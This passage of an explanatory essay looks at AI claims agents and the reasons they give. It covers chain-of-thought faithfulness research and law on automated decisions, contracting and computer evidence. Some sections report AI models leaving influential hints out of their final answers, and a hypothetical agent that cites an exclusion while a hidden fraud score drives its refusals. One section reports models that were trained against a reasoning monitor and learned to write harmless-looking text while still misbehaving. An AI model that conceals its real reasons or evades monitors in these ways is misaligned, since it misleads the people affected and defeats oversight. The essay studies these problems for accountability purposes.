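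A rougher count, based on keywords, found the hint in about 87.5% of working texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, which hardly called for a description of what had influenced them. In either case, the customer is worse off than the auditor, because she sees only the refusal letter, which is a final answer, and never the working text.

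An insurer that rents its model may not see the full working text either. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish this raw text from the summary a provider may release instead and from the explanation written for users. They warn that each step away from the raw text can remove signs of doubt or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

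Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but a model that mentions the hint may still omit other influences. Most of the models in the table are also well behind current ones. Even so, written reasoning may be becoming a weaker guide to what AI agents do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

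### Altering the working text

Researchers can also edit the working text and let the model continue from there. If they delete or reverse a step and the answer stays the same, the answer probably did not depend on that step. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which researchers removed the line "144 = 12 × 12" from a calculation of the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. In the pneumonia claim, an auditor could change "the cough was a respiratory condition" to "the cough was not a respiratory condition". If the agent still refused the claim under the exclusion, the refusal would probably not have depended on its finding about the cough.

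The result can mislead because a model may have several ways to reach the same answer, so the answer may stay the same even if the edited step contributed to it the first time. The answer may also change only because the edited text is unlike anything the model would normally produce.

Researchers can sometimes compare an explanation with the model's internal calculations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it used several processes together, including one that roughly matched "something near 36" with "something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Like the shoppers, it gave the explanation most people would expect. This inspection takes a lot of work and is hard to apply to large models.

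Working text is more likely to affect the answer when the task is too hard for the model to complete without it. Barez and colleagues discuss this as an argument for judging faithfulness task by task. An agent may need real intermediate steps to decide a claim that involves comparing dates, policy terms and medical records. But the insurer would have to test this on its own claims, because an agent could also decide to refuse as soon as it reads "inhaler" in the file, and only then write a page of analysis.

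### Reporting a cause and justifying a decision

Someone who asks "Why did you refuse my claim?" may be asking what caused the refusal or what justifies it. Bortolotti makes the same distinction about the stockings, since some shoppers may have thought the interviewer wanted good reasons for the choice. A justification has to give grounds that other people can check, but it doesn't have to describe what happened in anyone's head. The customer can check a claim about her cough, for example, by asking a doctor.

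Suppose the insurer's software also puts a fraud score in the prompt. An auditor runs the pneumonia claim 100 times with a high score and 100 times with a low one. The agent refuses 90 times with the high score and 20 times with the low one. Every refusal letter cites the inhaler and the exclusion, and none mentions the fraud score. The inhaler was in the file in all 200 runs, so it cannot explain the difference in refusals, but the fraud score can.

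Suppose also that the original claim had a high score, and a specialist later confirms that the cough was an early sign of a lung condition that led to the pneumonia. The exclusion then applies and the insurer can prove it, so the customer has no good argument for payment under the policy. The reason in the letter is legally sufficient, but it is a false, or at best seriously incomplete, account of what caused the refusal. The next customer with a high score may receive the same letter even if his cough had nothing to do with his illness.

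A human handler could do the same thing by refusing a claim because the customer was rude and then finding an exclusion that fits. Conversely, a handler who believes that every inhaler means asthma may honestly report her reason, but that reason does not satisfy the policy.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a stated reason can be useful for accountability even if the system composed it after the decision. When they trained three small models on examples that broke social norms, the models' stated reasons shifted from safety towards self-interest. Instructions in the prompt could suppress or bring out this shift. Stated reasons can therefore be evidence of how someone trained or instructed a system, even though they don't establish which fact decided a particular claim.

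A persuasive reason is not evidence of the cause either. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a language model that already knows what a person chose can explain the choice plausibly without identifying what produced it. The insurer could give the pneumonia file to a model that had no part in the decision, tell it that the claim was refused, and probably get an equally persuasive letter.

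Whoever tests a justification must also be able to recognise a bad one. Li and colleagues asked a panel of three OpenAI models to judge other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The panel had the code, the written reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Human reviewers had rated 34 of the analyses as incorrect, but the panel rated only four of these as incorrect, often choosing "partially correct" instead. A second model would be a poor check on the reasons in a refusal letter if it missed bad reasoning as often.

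An essay on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, favours holding public authorities to the human standard of explanation when AI has supported their decisions. The authority would explain itself in ordinary language, answer questions and remain fully responsible, even if nobody could follow the underlying calculation. This would help a person who wants to contest a decision, and it is close to what a legal right to an explanation is usually meant to achieve. But it would not have revealed the effect of the fraud score.

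### Why American courts rarely question officials about their thinking

When American courts review a government decision, they generally look at the justification given for it and don't ask officials what they were thinking. The leading case is *United States v. Morgan* (1941). Firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards had challenged the maximum rates that the Secretary of Agriculture set for their services. A lower court allowed their lawyers to question the Secretary under oath about how he had reached his decision, including how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court held that he should not have been questioned, because judges can't be questioned this way about their judgments and the administrative process deserves the same respect.

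The protection depends partly on the official having recorded proper reasons. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), about a plan to build a motorway through a park in Memphis, the Supreme Court held that officials may have to testify if they made no formal findings that a court could review, or if there is strong evidence of bad faith.

Courts can also disbelieve a stated reason that would be enough to justify the decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship in the census, and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court accepted that he could lawfully add the question. But internal records showed that he had wanted it long before the Justice Department requested it, and that his staff had looked for another department to make the request. The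 Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back. It had earlier halted an order for the Secretary to testify, so the challengers succeeded without questioning him.

The *Morgan* rule protects government officials but not private insurers, so a customer who sues an American insurer can usually have her lawyer question the claims handler under oath. The stockings experiment suggests, however, that the handler's answers may be sincere but wrong. The rule's rationale also fits AI agents poorly, because rerunning a claim with a different fraud score takes no official's time and intrudes on nobody's private deliberations. An agency might have other grounds for keeping its prompts secret, such as preventing fraud, but it would need to argue for them separately.

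### Whether AI systems should meet a higher standard

Philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to demand more transparency from AI systems than from people. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think the demands on AI are often unrealistic because people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. They argue that society lets people make important decisions although much of their thinking is hidden, even from themselves, so an AI system that can be as open as a person in every respect that matters should be acceptable too.

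The experiments on stockings and swapped photographs support the first part of this argument. So does a study described in the British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist. It concluded that people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. The researchers warn that stricter transparency rules for algorithms could harm the public if the algorithms are more accurate than the people they replace. As the magazine points out, someone has to show that the algorithms are more accurate.

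Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reject a single standard and argue that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Barez and colleagues also defend a stricter standard. They point out that in important matters others can check a person's account against documents and other direct evidence, while people often rely on a model's working text without any such check. That is true of much current practice, but it is a fault in how people use the systems. An insurer with good logs has independent evidence of what its agent did.

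Their argument about inspection is stronger. Nobody may scan a claims handler's brain or give her a lie detector test to find out why she refused a claim, but there is no similar objection to examining a model. Looking inside a large model is still difficult, but rerunning a claim with a different fraud score is easy, and nobody can do that with a handler. It is reasonable to expect more evidence about causes from an insurer that can get it easily. The evidence also matters more, because a hidden influence on the AI agent can affect every claim.

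Both sides are therefore partly right. There seems to be little reason to hold an agent's letter to a different standard from a handler's when the customer wants grounds she can contest. But if an auditor asks what is causing four hundred refusals, the insurer should test the agent as well as collect its explanations.

A stricter standard could still backfire if the insurer tries to meet it by training the agent to give better-looking reasons. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues rewarded models partly on whether a monitor found anything wrong in their working text. The models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave. A claims agent rewarded for acceptable explanations could similarly stop mentioning the fraud score but keep refusing the same claims.

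## When the law treats an automated output as a decision

A refusal can rest on good reasons and still be invalid because whoever issued it had no power to decide. How much this matters depends on who is refusing. An insurer that refuses a claim is only stating its position on a contract. If the policy covers the pneumonia, the insurer owes the £4,200 whoever or whatever wrote the refusal. A government decision can itself change someone's legal position, for example by granting a licence or cancelling a debt, so who made it and how matter more in public law.

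### A tax concession that nobody had decided to make

Legislation normally gives a power to the holder of an office, who can often delegate it to staff. Whoever uses the power must legally hold it and must consider the matter themselves. Where the law leaves room for judgement, they must also weigh the merits of the case, not just apply a fixed rule.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide the legal effect of a computer-generated letter whose contents no official had considered. Mr Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. He owed about A$1,157,000, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. The official handling the request, Mr Celantano, spoke to both men and then keyed some details into a template. The software produced a letter agreeing to accept a lump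 sum of A$839,115.43, described as including interest. Mr Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. Mr Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had issued the letter in error, and refused to cancel most of the interest.

All three judges thought the letter, read naturally, meant that the payment would clear the whole debt. But two of them held that nobody had decided to cancel the interest. In their view, a decision needs both a mental process that reaches a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Mr Celantano had agreed to a payment date but had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but expected such cases to be rare.

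Justice Kerr disagreed. He thought the need for a human mental process was fast becoming "an artefact of the past", because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. Mr Celantano was doing his job and had the legal authority to cancel the interest. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs it without checking. He argued that if the tax office could disown such a letter, nobody could safely rely on its correspondence. The bank, which was not a party to the case, had also relied on the letter.

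Kerr's approach would still have let the tax office undo some misprints, because Australian law lets an agency treat some seriously flawed decisions as having no effect and make them again. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to argue that this was one of those decisions. A drawback of Kerr's approach is that if an AI agent wrongly cancelled the interest in 10,000 letters, each letter would count as a decision until someone set it aside. But that burden would fall on the agency, which chose the software and could have checked the letters.

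The majority's test creates a more basic problem for AI agents. If an agent reads and answers a request without any official taking part, there is no human mental process, so the test suggests that there is no decision. A person whose request was refused might welcome this, because the request would still be open, but a person who was granted a concession could lose it. *Addressing disconnection*, an article on Australian administrative law, argues that the courts' emphasis on a mental process fits badly with decisions made with little or no human input, and that case law and regulation need to change. The majority accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every legal issue, which leaves some room for change.

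### Statutes that let a machine decide

Parliaments can avoid the problem by authorising automated decisions in advance. The standard Australian method attributes the machine's output to a person. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission new legislation, requires express legal authority for any system that makes administrative decisions. The legislation must also name an office-holder, usually a minister or agency head, as ultimately responsible, and it typically provides that a decision by the system "is taken to be made by" that person.

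This is a legal fiction, because the minister may never have heard of the case. It settles whether a decision exists and gives a court or an ombudsman someone to question, but it does not make the decision a good one. The guidance therefore calls for more caution with decisions that require judgement, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person to hold a licence. Officials who want to automate those decisions must first get advice from the Attorney-General's Department. Parliamentary committees also look for systems that would apply preset criteria inflexibly to cases that deserve individual attention.

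Germany has a stricter rule. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a formal decision entirely by automated means only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to impose a fine. A margin of appreciation is room to assess whether the conditions are met at all, with only limited review by the courts. Mr Pintarich's request would fail the second condition, because the Australian statute left it to officials to judge whether cancelling the interest was fair and reasonable.

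*Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a survey of the country's law on automated administration, reports that authorities have so far used full automation under these rules in only a few areas, such as broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. The line also doesn't quite separate easy decisions from hard ones. Some legal terms, such as "prevailing public interest", take careful judgement to apply, but the law recognises only one correct answer, which a court can check in full. Section 35a does not clearly exclude decisions that depend on such terms from full automation, and scholars disagree about whether it should. "Respiratory condition" in the travel policy is a similar term. If a public body ran the insurance scheme, a German legislature might be able to let an AI agent decide whether a cough counts as one.

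German tax law has a separate provision, which allows automated assessments unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can give such a reason in a special section of the tax return. The tax office's risk-detection software and random checks also send cases to staff. Under general administrative law, an authority that automates decisions must consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the system would otherwise miss, which helps protect people when a form has no field for a decisive fact.

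A decision that breaches section 35a may still stand. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that scholars generally regard a decision automated without legal permission as unlawful but not void, and a court may disregard the breach as a procedural error. If the decision required discretion, the flaw is more serious and the decision may be void. Bavaria's 2022 law omits both of section 35a's conditions and instead requires authorities to check their decision-making algorithms regularly and to offer people advice and hearings with a human.

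### Australia's unfinished reform

Australia has good reason to want general rules. The government's Robodebt scheme used an automated method to claim debts from welfare recipients, largely by averaging their annual income across the year. In 2023, a royal commission found the scheme unlawful and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, complained that the government has accepted both recommendations but implemented neither.

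The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025, and iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has given the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework for federal agencies. Kate Chaney MP introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would make agencies disclose where they automate decisions, let staff override high-risk ones, and give people a right to a quick review. As a private member's bill, it is unlikely to pass without the government's support.

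A smaller reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. From then, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law must include key details of their automated decision-making in their privacy policies, according to *What is ADM?* (2025), a guide by the law firm HSF Kramer. The policies should help people find out that a system exists, but they won't give the reasons for a decision against them.

Chaney's main example is a tool that sets the level of support for older people who receive care at home. For most of a year, staff could not override its result even when they believed it was wrong. The government has since allowed them to, but only in "clearly incorrect" cases. Unlike the official in *Pintarich*, who had the power to decide but didn't use it, the aged care officials had formed a view of the case but couldn't act on it. A rule that only requires a decision to have legal authority would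 not prevent this.

### When a score is the decision

Data protection law protects people from some automated decisions by public bodies and private firms. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm relying on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The limits are stricter for health data, which an insurer would almost certainly need to use in deciding a claim about pneumonia.

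Firms can try to avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

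The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the decision would be the bank's alone and the bank, unlike the agency, couldn't explain the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a person doesn't have to object before it applies.

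Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one objection to the judgment. Whether a person took part in a decision is fairly objective, but whether the bank relied heavily on a score is uncertain and may be hard for a customer to prove. Someone with only a refusal letter does face that difficulty, but reliance is easier to measure with access to the bank's records. If the bank refused 95% of applicants with low scores and 5% of similar applicants with high ones, it would struggle to argue that its staff decided independently of the score.

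The same could happen to the pneumonia claim if the insurer bought its fraud scores from another company. A handler who refused nearly every claim with a high score would be in much the same position as the bank, and the company that supplied the score might have made the decision without seeing the policy. Much then depends on whether the handler was meaningfully involved or only signed the refusal.

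The UK has loosened its version of the rule. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives organisations more freedom to automate decisions, provided they tell people and let them ask for human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use health data remain under tighter limits, so a British insurer that let its agent refuse the pneumonia claim without human involvement would need either the customer's explicit consent or a basis in substantial public interest combined with a contractual or legal ground.

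The EU may follow part of the way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which firms may automate decisions. The new text would also make clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. At present, an insurer that used human handlers last year may find it hard to argue that an AI agent is necessary this year. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on the wider package of changes. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

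### What the person is entitled to know

Once a decision falls under Article 22, the GDPR also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak.

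The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. The company might satisfy this by telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against her right to know.

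This comes close to asking for the causes of a decision and not just a justification. With a conventional credit formula, one calculation shows how much a fact mattered. For the insurer's agent, the accurate explanation may be a change in how often it refused the claim, from 5 of 100 runs without the inhaler in the file to 60 of 100 with it. The agent's own stated reasons would be easier to obtain but less reliable.

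Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. For most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, it covers a decision that a deployer bases on the system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so an employer could not avoid it by having a manager confirm a rejection. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

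The right will probably have little practical effect until the Annex III rules start to apply in December 2027, and even then it won't cover travel claims. Article 86 also puts the duty to explain on the deployer. Unless the deployer has access to the model and the logs, it can explain little more than where the system fits into its process.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. People harmed by a public body can sometimes rely instead on the Constitution, which forbids the government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. For a teacher with a protected interest in keeping a job, due process usually includes notice of the reasons for dismissal and a fair chance to answer them.

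In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged the way their school district measured their performance. A private company, SAS, compared students' test results with the results its statistical model predicted, and attributed the difference to their teachers. The district wanted to use low teacher scores as a ground for ending contracts. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, so teachers could see their scores but could not work out how SAS had calculated them.

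The federal court refused to dismiss the due process claim. The district had conceded that teachers could not verify or replicate their scores with the information they received. A teacher could therefore lose her job because of an error in the data or the code that she had no way to find. The district had also told teachers that it would not promptly correct an individual score, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, at further cost, and this might change everyone else's score.

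The court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims, including the argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all. It did not find that any score was wrong, or that a public body may never use a secret algorithm. The parties settled later that year, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of these scores as long as teachers had no way to verify them.

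The court treated the ability to repeat the calculation as part of a fair chance to answer the case, so its reasoning applies directly to reruns. An AI agent's output would be harder to check than the Houston scores. A teacher with the SAS code and data could in principle have reproduced her score exactly, whereas rerunning a language model's assessment might give a different result each time. But a court would also have to compare the agent with the alternative, such as a head teacher's impression of a lesson. That impression can't be replicated either, and the law has long accepted such impressions as evidence. The teacher can at least question the head about it at a hearing, and bring a colleague who saw the same lesson.

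Due process limits only public bodies, so it would not help the customer against a private insurer. She would have to rely on her contract, insurance regulation and data protection law.

### Contracts that no person has read

Contract law has had less trouble with automation because courts generally ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the parties' words and conduct, not what the parties privately thought. Kerr wanted to read the tax office's letter the same way. Mr Pintarich's lawyers tried to argue that the letter was an offer, which he had accepted by paying. They raised the point only after the judges suggested it at the appeal hearing, and the court ruled that it was too late.

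Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Section 14 confirms that the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what the agents did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The Act defines "electronic agent" broadly, as a program or other automated means that acts without review by an individual. In their official comments, the drafters considered software that could learn from experience and change its own instructions, and they expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

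The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, takes a similar approach in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template that has no force until a country enacts it. A contract is not invalid merely because an automated system formed it. If the parties have agreed how to attribute the system's actions, their agreement governs. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to perform it. The system is a tool and has no rights or duties of its own.

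Suppose the insurer's agent instead offers the customer £42,000 to settle her £4,200 claim, and she accepts. Under either law, the insurer could not escape the contract merely because no employee had approved the offer, but it could argue that the offer was a mistake. In English law and many related systems, a contract fails if one party was mistaken about its terms and the other party knew it. The customer has the hospital bill in front of her, so a court would probably find that she knew. The question is much harder if her own AI agent accepts the offer while she is asleep.

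### Whose knowledge counts

Singapore's highest court faced a version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. One of B2C2's founders had written the program to offer ether for sale at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin if it couldn't find enough market data. The market price at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 bitcoin.

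In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine's staff cut the platform off from outside prices. Its software then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, and bought ether on their behalf at whatever price was on offer. B2C2's program sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and Quoine replied that the contracts were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known of the mistake.

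No person knew of the trades when the programs made them, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They reasoned that because the program was deterministic and did only what he had instructed it to do, his state of mind was the one behind the offer. They then asked whether he had known or foreseen that someone would accept the fallback price only by mistake, and had meant to profit from that mistake. The mistake argument failed because the trial judge had found that he set the price mainly to protect B2C2 from trading without reliable data. The majority also held that the buyers' mistake was about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contracts.

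One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. He thought it artificial to search for knowledge in the mind of someone who had not foreseen these events. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He concluded that such a trader would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong, and he would therefore have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades.

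### Agents whose conduct nobody programmed

The majority's test worked because somebody had typed in the number 10, but nobody typed in £42,000 or wrote a rule telling the customer's agent to accept it. The company that trained her agent's model knows nothing about her claim. Another company may have built the software around the model, and she may only have written "Deal with my insurer for me". A court looking for a programmer who foresaw a mistaken offer would almost always find none. The insurer would then be bound by an offer that any human recipient would have recognised as an error.

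Running the agent in a deterministic mode would not solve this. Its output would be as repeatable as that of B2C2's program, but nobody could have predicted it by reading the instructions. The programmer in *Quoine* was linked to the price because he had chosen it, and repeatability alone cannot show such a choice. The trial judge recognised that the law might have to develop differently for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

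The test would still cover deliberate exploitation. If a trading firm's prompt told its agent to look for obvious pricing errors and accept them before anyone noticed, the person who wrote the prompt would have the kind of knowledge the majority looked for. A firm could also acquire that knowledge later, because the majority counted what the programmer learned up to the time of the contract. A firm that had seen its agent exploit such errors could not easily plead ignorance when the agent did so again. The test therefore gives firms a perverse incentive not to monitor their agents, since a firm that never looked could more easily plead ignorance.

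A court might instead treat the agent's records as a substitute for knowledge. The customer's agent might have written "This offer is ten times the bill and is probably a typing error" in its working text just before accepting. Ignoring that sentence would be odd, but relying on it is risky, because working text may not describe what produced the acceptance, and a user whose agent kept no record would be in a stronger position. The sentence does at least show that the likely error could be noticed from the information available.

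Lord Mance's approach depends on what a reasonable person would have thought, so a court need not decide whether the agent "knew" anything. A reasonable person who saw an offer of £42,000 for a £4,200 bill would suspect an error. UNCITRAL's model law also uses a reasonableness test for unexpected actions. A party cannot rely on an automated system's action if the person behind the system could not reasonably have expected it and the party knew or should have known this.

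That rule suits AI agents better than the programmer test, but courts would still have to decide how specifically a firm must foresee an error. An insurer that has tested its agent may know that the agent misplaces a decimal point in about one offer in 1,000. The insurer could reasonably have expected such an offer eventually, even though it did not expect the particular one in dispute. If that general knowledge were enough to bind the insurer, careful testing would leave it worse off than a competitor that had never tested its agent. It would make more sense to ask whether the insurer could have expected this offer to this customer, and to rely on other rules to make firms test their agents.

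## How courts treat computer records and AI output as proof

Suppose the customer sues the insurer for her £4,200. The insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies. If she also claims damages for late payment, which English law allows, the court may look at how the insurer handled the claim. If the insurer used a claims handler, it can call the handler as a witness, but if it used an AI agent, it has only records of what the agent did and has to persuade the court to rely on them.

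### Questioning a handler and testing an agent

A witness swears or affirms that she will tell the truth. If she lies, she commits perjury, for which an English court can imprison her for up to seven years. The other side can also cross-examine her, which means questioning her to expose weaknesses in her evidence. Lawyers traditionally look for four weaknesses: the witness may have misread the situation, forgotten it, described it unclearly or lied about it.

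| Possible weakness | Question for the handler | Nearest test of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Which pages of the medical records did you read? | Compare the pages in the logged prompt with the hospital's copies |
| Forgetting | What do you remember without your notes? | Check that nobody has altered the log |
| Unclear wording | What did you mean by "exclusion applies"? | Look up the policy term the agent retrieved |
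| Lying or bias | Had you already decided to refuse? | Run the claim again without the suspected influence |

Courts test software through the people and documents around it, because a program cannot take an oath or be sent to prison. A lawyer could question an AI agent, but its answers would be new text, not a recollection of the decision. Authentication is proof that a record is what the party offering it says it is. Disclosure requires each side to hand over relevant documents, including those that hurt its own case. An expert can examine the system and be cross-examined about it.

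Cross-examination works poorly on a witness who is sincerely wrong about her own reasons. But the customer could personally question a human handler, whereas testing an AI agent requires access to the system and someone who understands it. An English dispute over £4,200 would normally go to the small claims track, where parties need the court's permission to use expert evidence.

Courts have long accepted business records without testimony from the people who wrote them. American federal courts admit a handler's note if she made it at about the time of the events and as a regular practice, unless the other side shows that it is untrustworthy. English civil courts admit such notes more freely, then decide how much weight to give them, based partly on when the author wrote them and whether she had a motive to mislead. These rules were designed for records that start with a person who knew the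 facts, but the agent's log was generated by software.

### The shortfalls that Horizon recorded

The UK's Post Office scandal showed the danger of trusting computer records too readily. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. Subpostmasters, mostly self-employed, ran these branches under contract. Horizon recorded sales, payments and cash deliveries, and calculated how much money and stock each branch should hold. Subpostmasters counted what was there, and the Post Office usually expected them to make up any shortfall.

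Suppose a software fault records a £2,000 cash delivery twice. The branch correctly holds £10,000, but Horizon calculates that it should hold £12,000. The screen shows the same £2,000 shortfall as it would if someone had stolen the money.

According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in Disputes* (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. There had been only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. The annual rate rose from about 8 to more than 50. This increase should have made someone suspect the software, but each court saw only one defendant with an unexplained shortfall. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) calls the effect on people's lives "disastrous". Some people went to prison,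 and some died before they received compensation.

### Why defendants could not rebut the presumption

English law once required a party relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the history of this rule, which was section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Parliament did so, and from 2000 the courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

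A defendant needed only to show that Horizon might have been faulty, and the prosecution would then have to prove that it was working. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence she needed. Fujitsu's engineers kept records of known errors and could change branch data remotely, while a subpostmaster could see little more than her own branch's transactions and totals. The Post Office also brought most of the prosecutions itself, so it was responsible for disclosing evidence against its own claim that it had lost money.

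In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because of serious failures of investigation and disclosure. It found that the Post Office had treated shortfalls shown by Horizon, its unreliable accounting system, as proven losses, and had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing. Many had pleaded guilty, often to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft conviction or prison, so no court tested the evidence against them. The chair of the official inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, later found that senior and junior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, as reported in Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*.

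The evidence came out once subpostmasters could afford to look for it. In *Bates v Post Office*, about 550 of them sued together, obtained Fujitsu's error records and hired an expert. The High Court ruled in December 2019 that faults in Horizon had repeatedly caused false shortfalls. Proper disclosure would have given many defendants the means to rebut the presumption that computers work correctly, so the presumption was only part of the problem. But it allowed the Post Office to prosecute without first showing that Horizon worked.

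### The 2024 Act and the unfinished reform

Overturning the convictions one at a time was slow, so Parliament quashed most of the rest together through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which became law on 24 May 2024. This was extraordinary, because Parliament normally lets the courts decide whether a conviction is safe. The Act excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld, as well as prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefits fraud. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that reviews of the department's cases were still progressing slowly.

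The presumption appears to remain in force, though the convictions no longer stand. The Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption, which closed on 15 April 2025. It promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course", but its page on the call for evidence lists no outcome. BCS (2025), the chartered institute for IT, is among the bodies that had called for a review. Computer Weekly quotes the BCS submission, which describes the presumption as "increasingly unfit", and reports that the former lawyer Stephen Mason proposed a regularly updated code of practice for judges and lawyers.

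Simply restoring section 69 would be difficult. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports that the ministry worries cases would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device was working. The ministry therefore suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of AI. This would exclude material that a device captures, such as text messages and photographs. The ministry would also exclude breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result.

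An AI agent's log would contain both kinds of record. The email it sent is a captured communication, while its finding that the cough was a respiratory condition was generated by the software. The presumption also fits AI agents badly, because a language model can produce a false statement when every chip and program is working as designed. Showing that the computer was "operating correctly" therefore does little to show that the statement is true. The ministry's review covers only criminal cases, so a reform along these lines might not help the customer in a civil claim.

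### Proposed Rule 707

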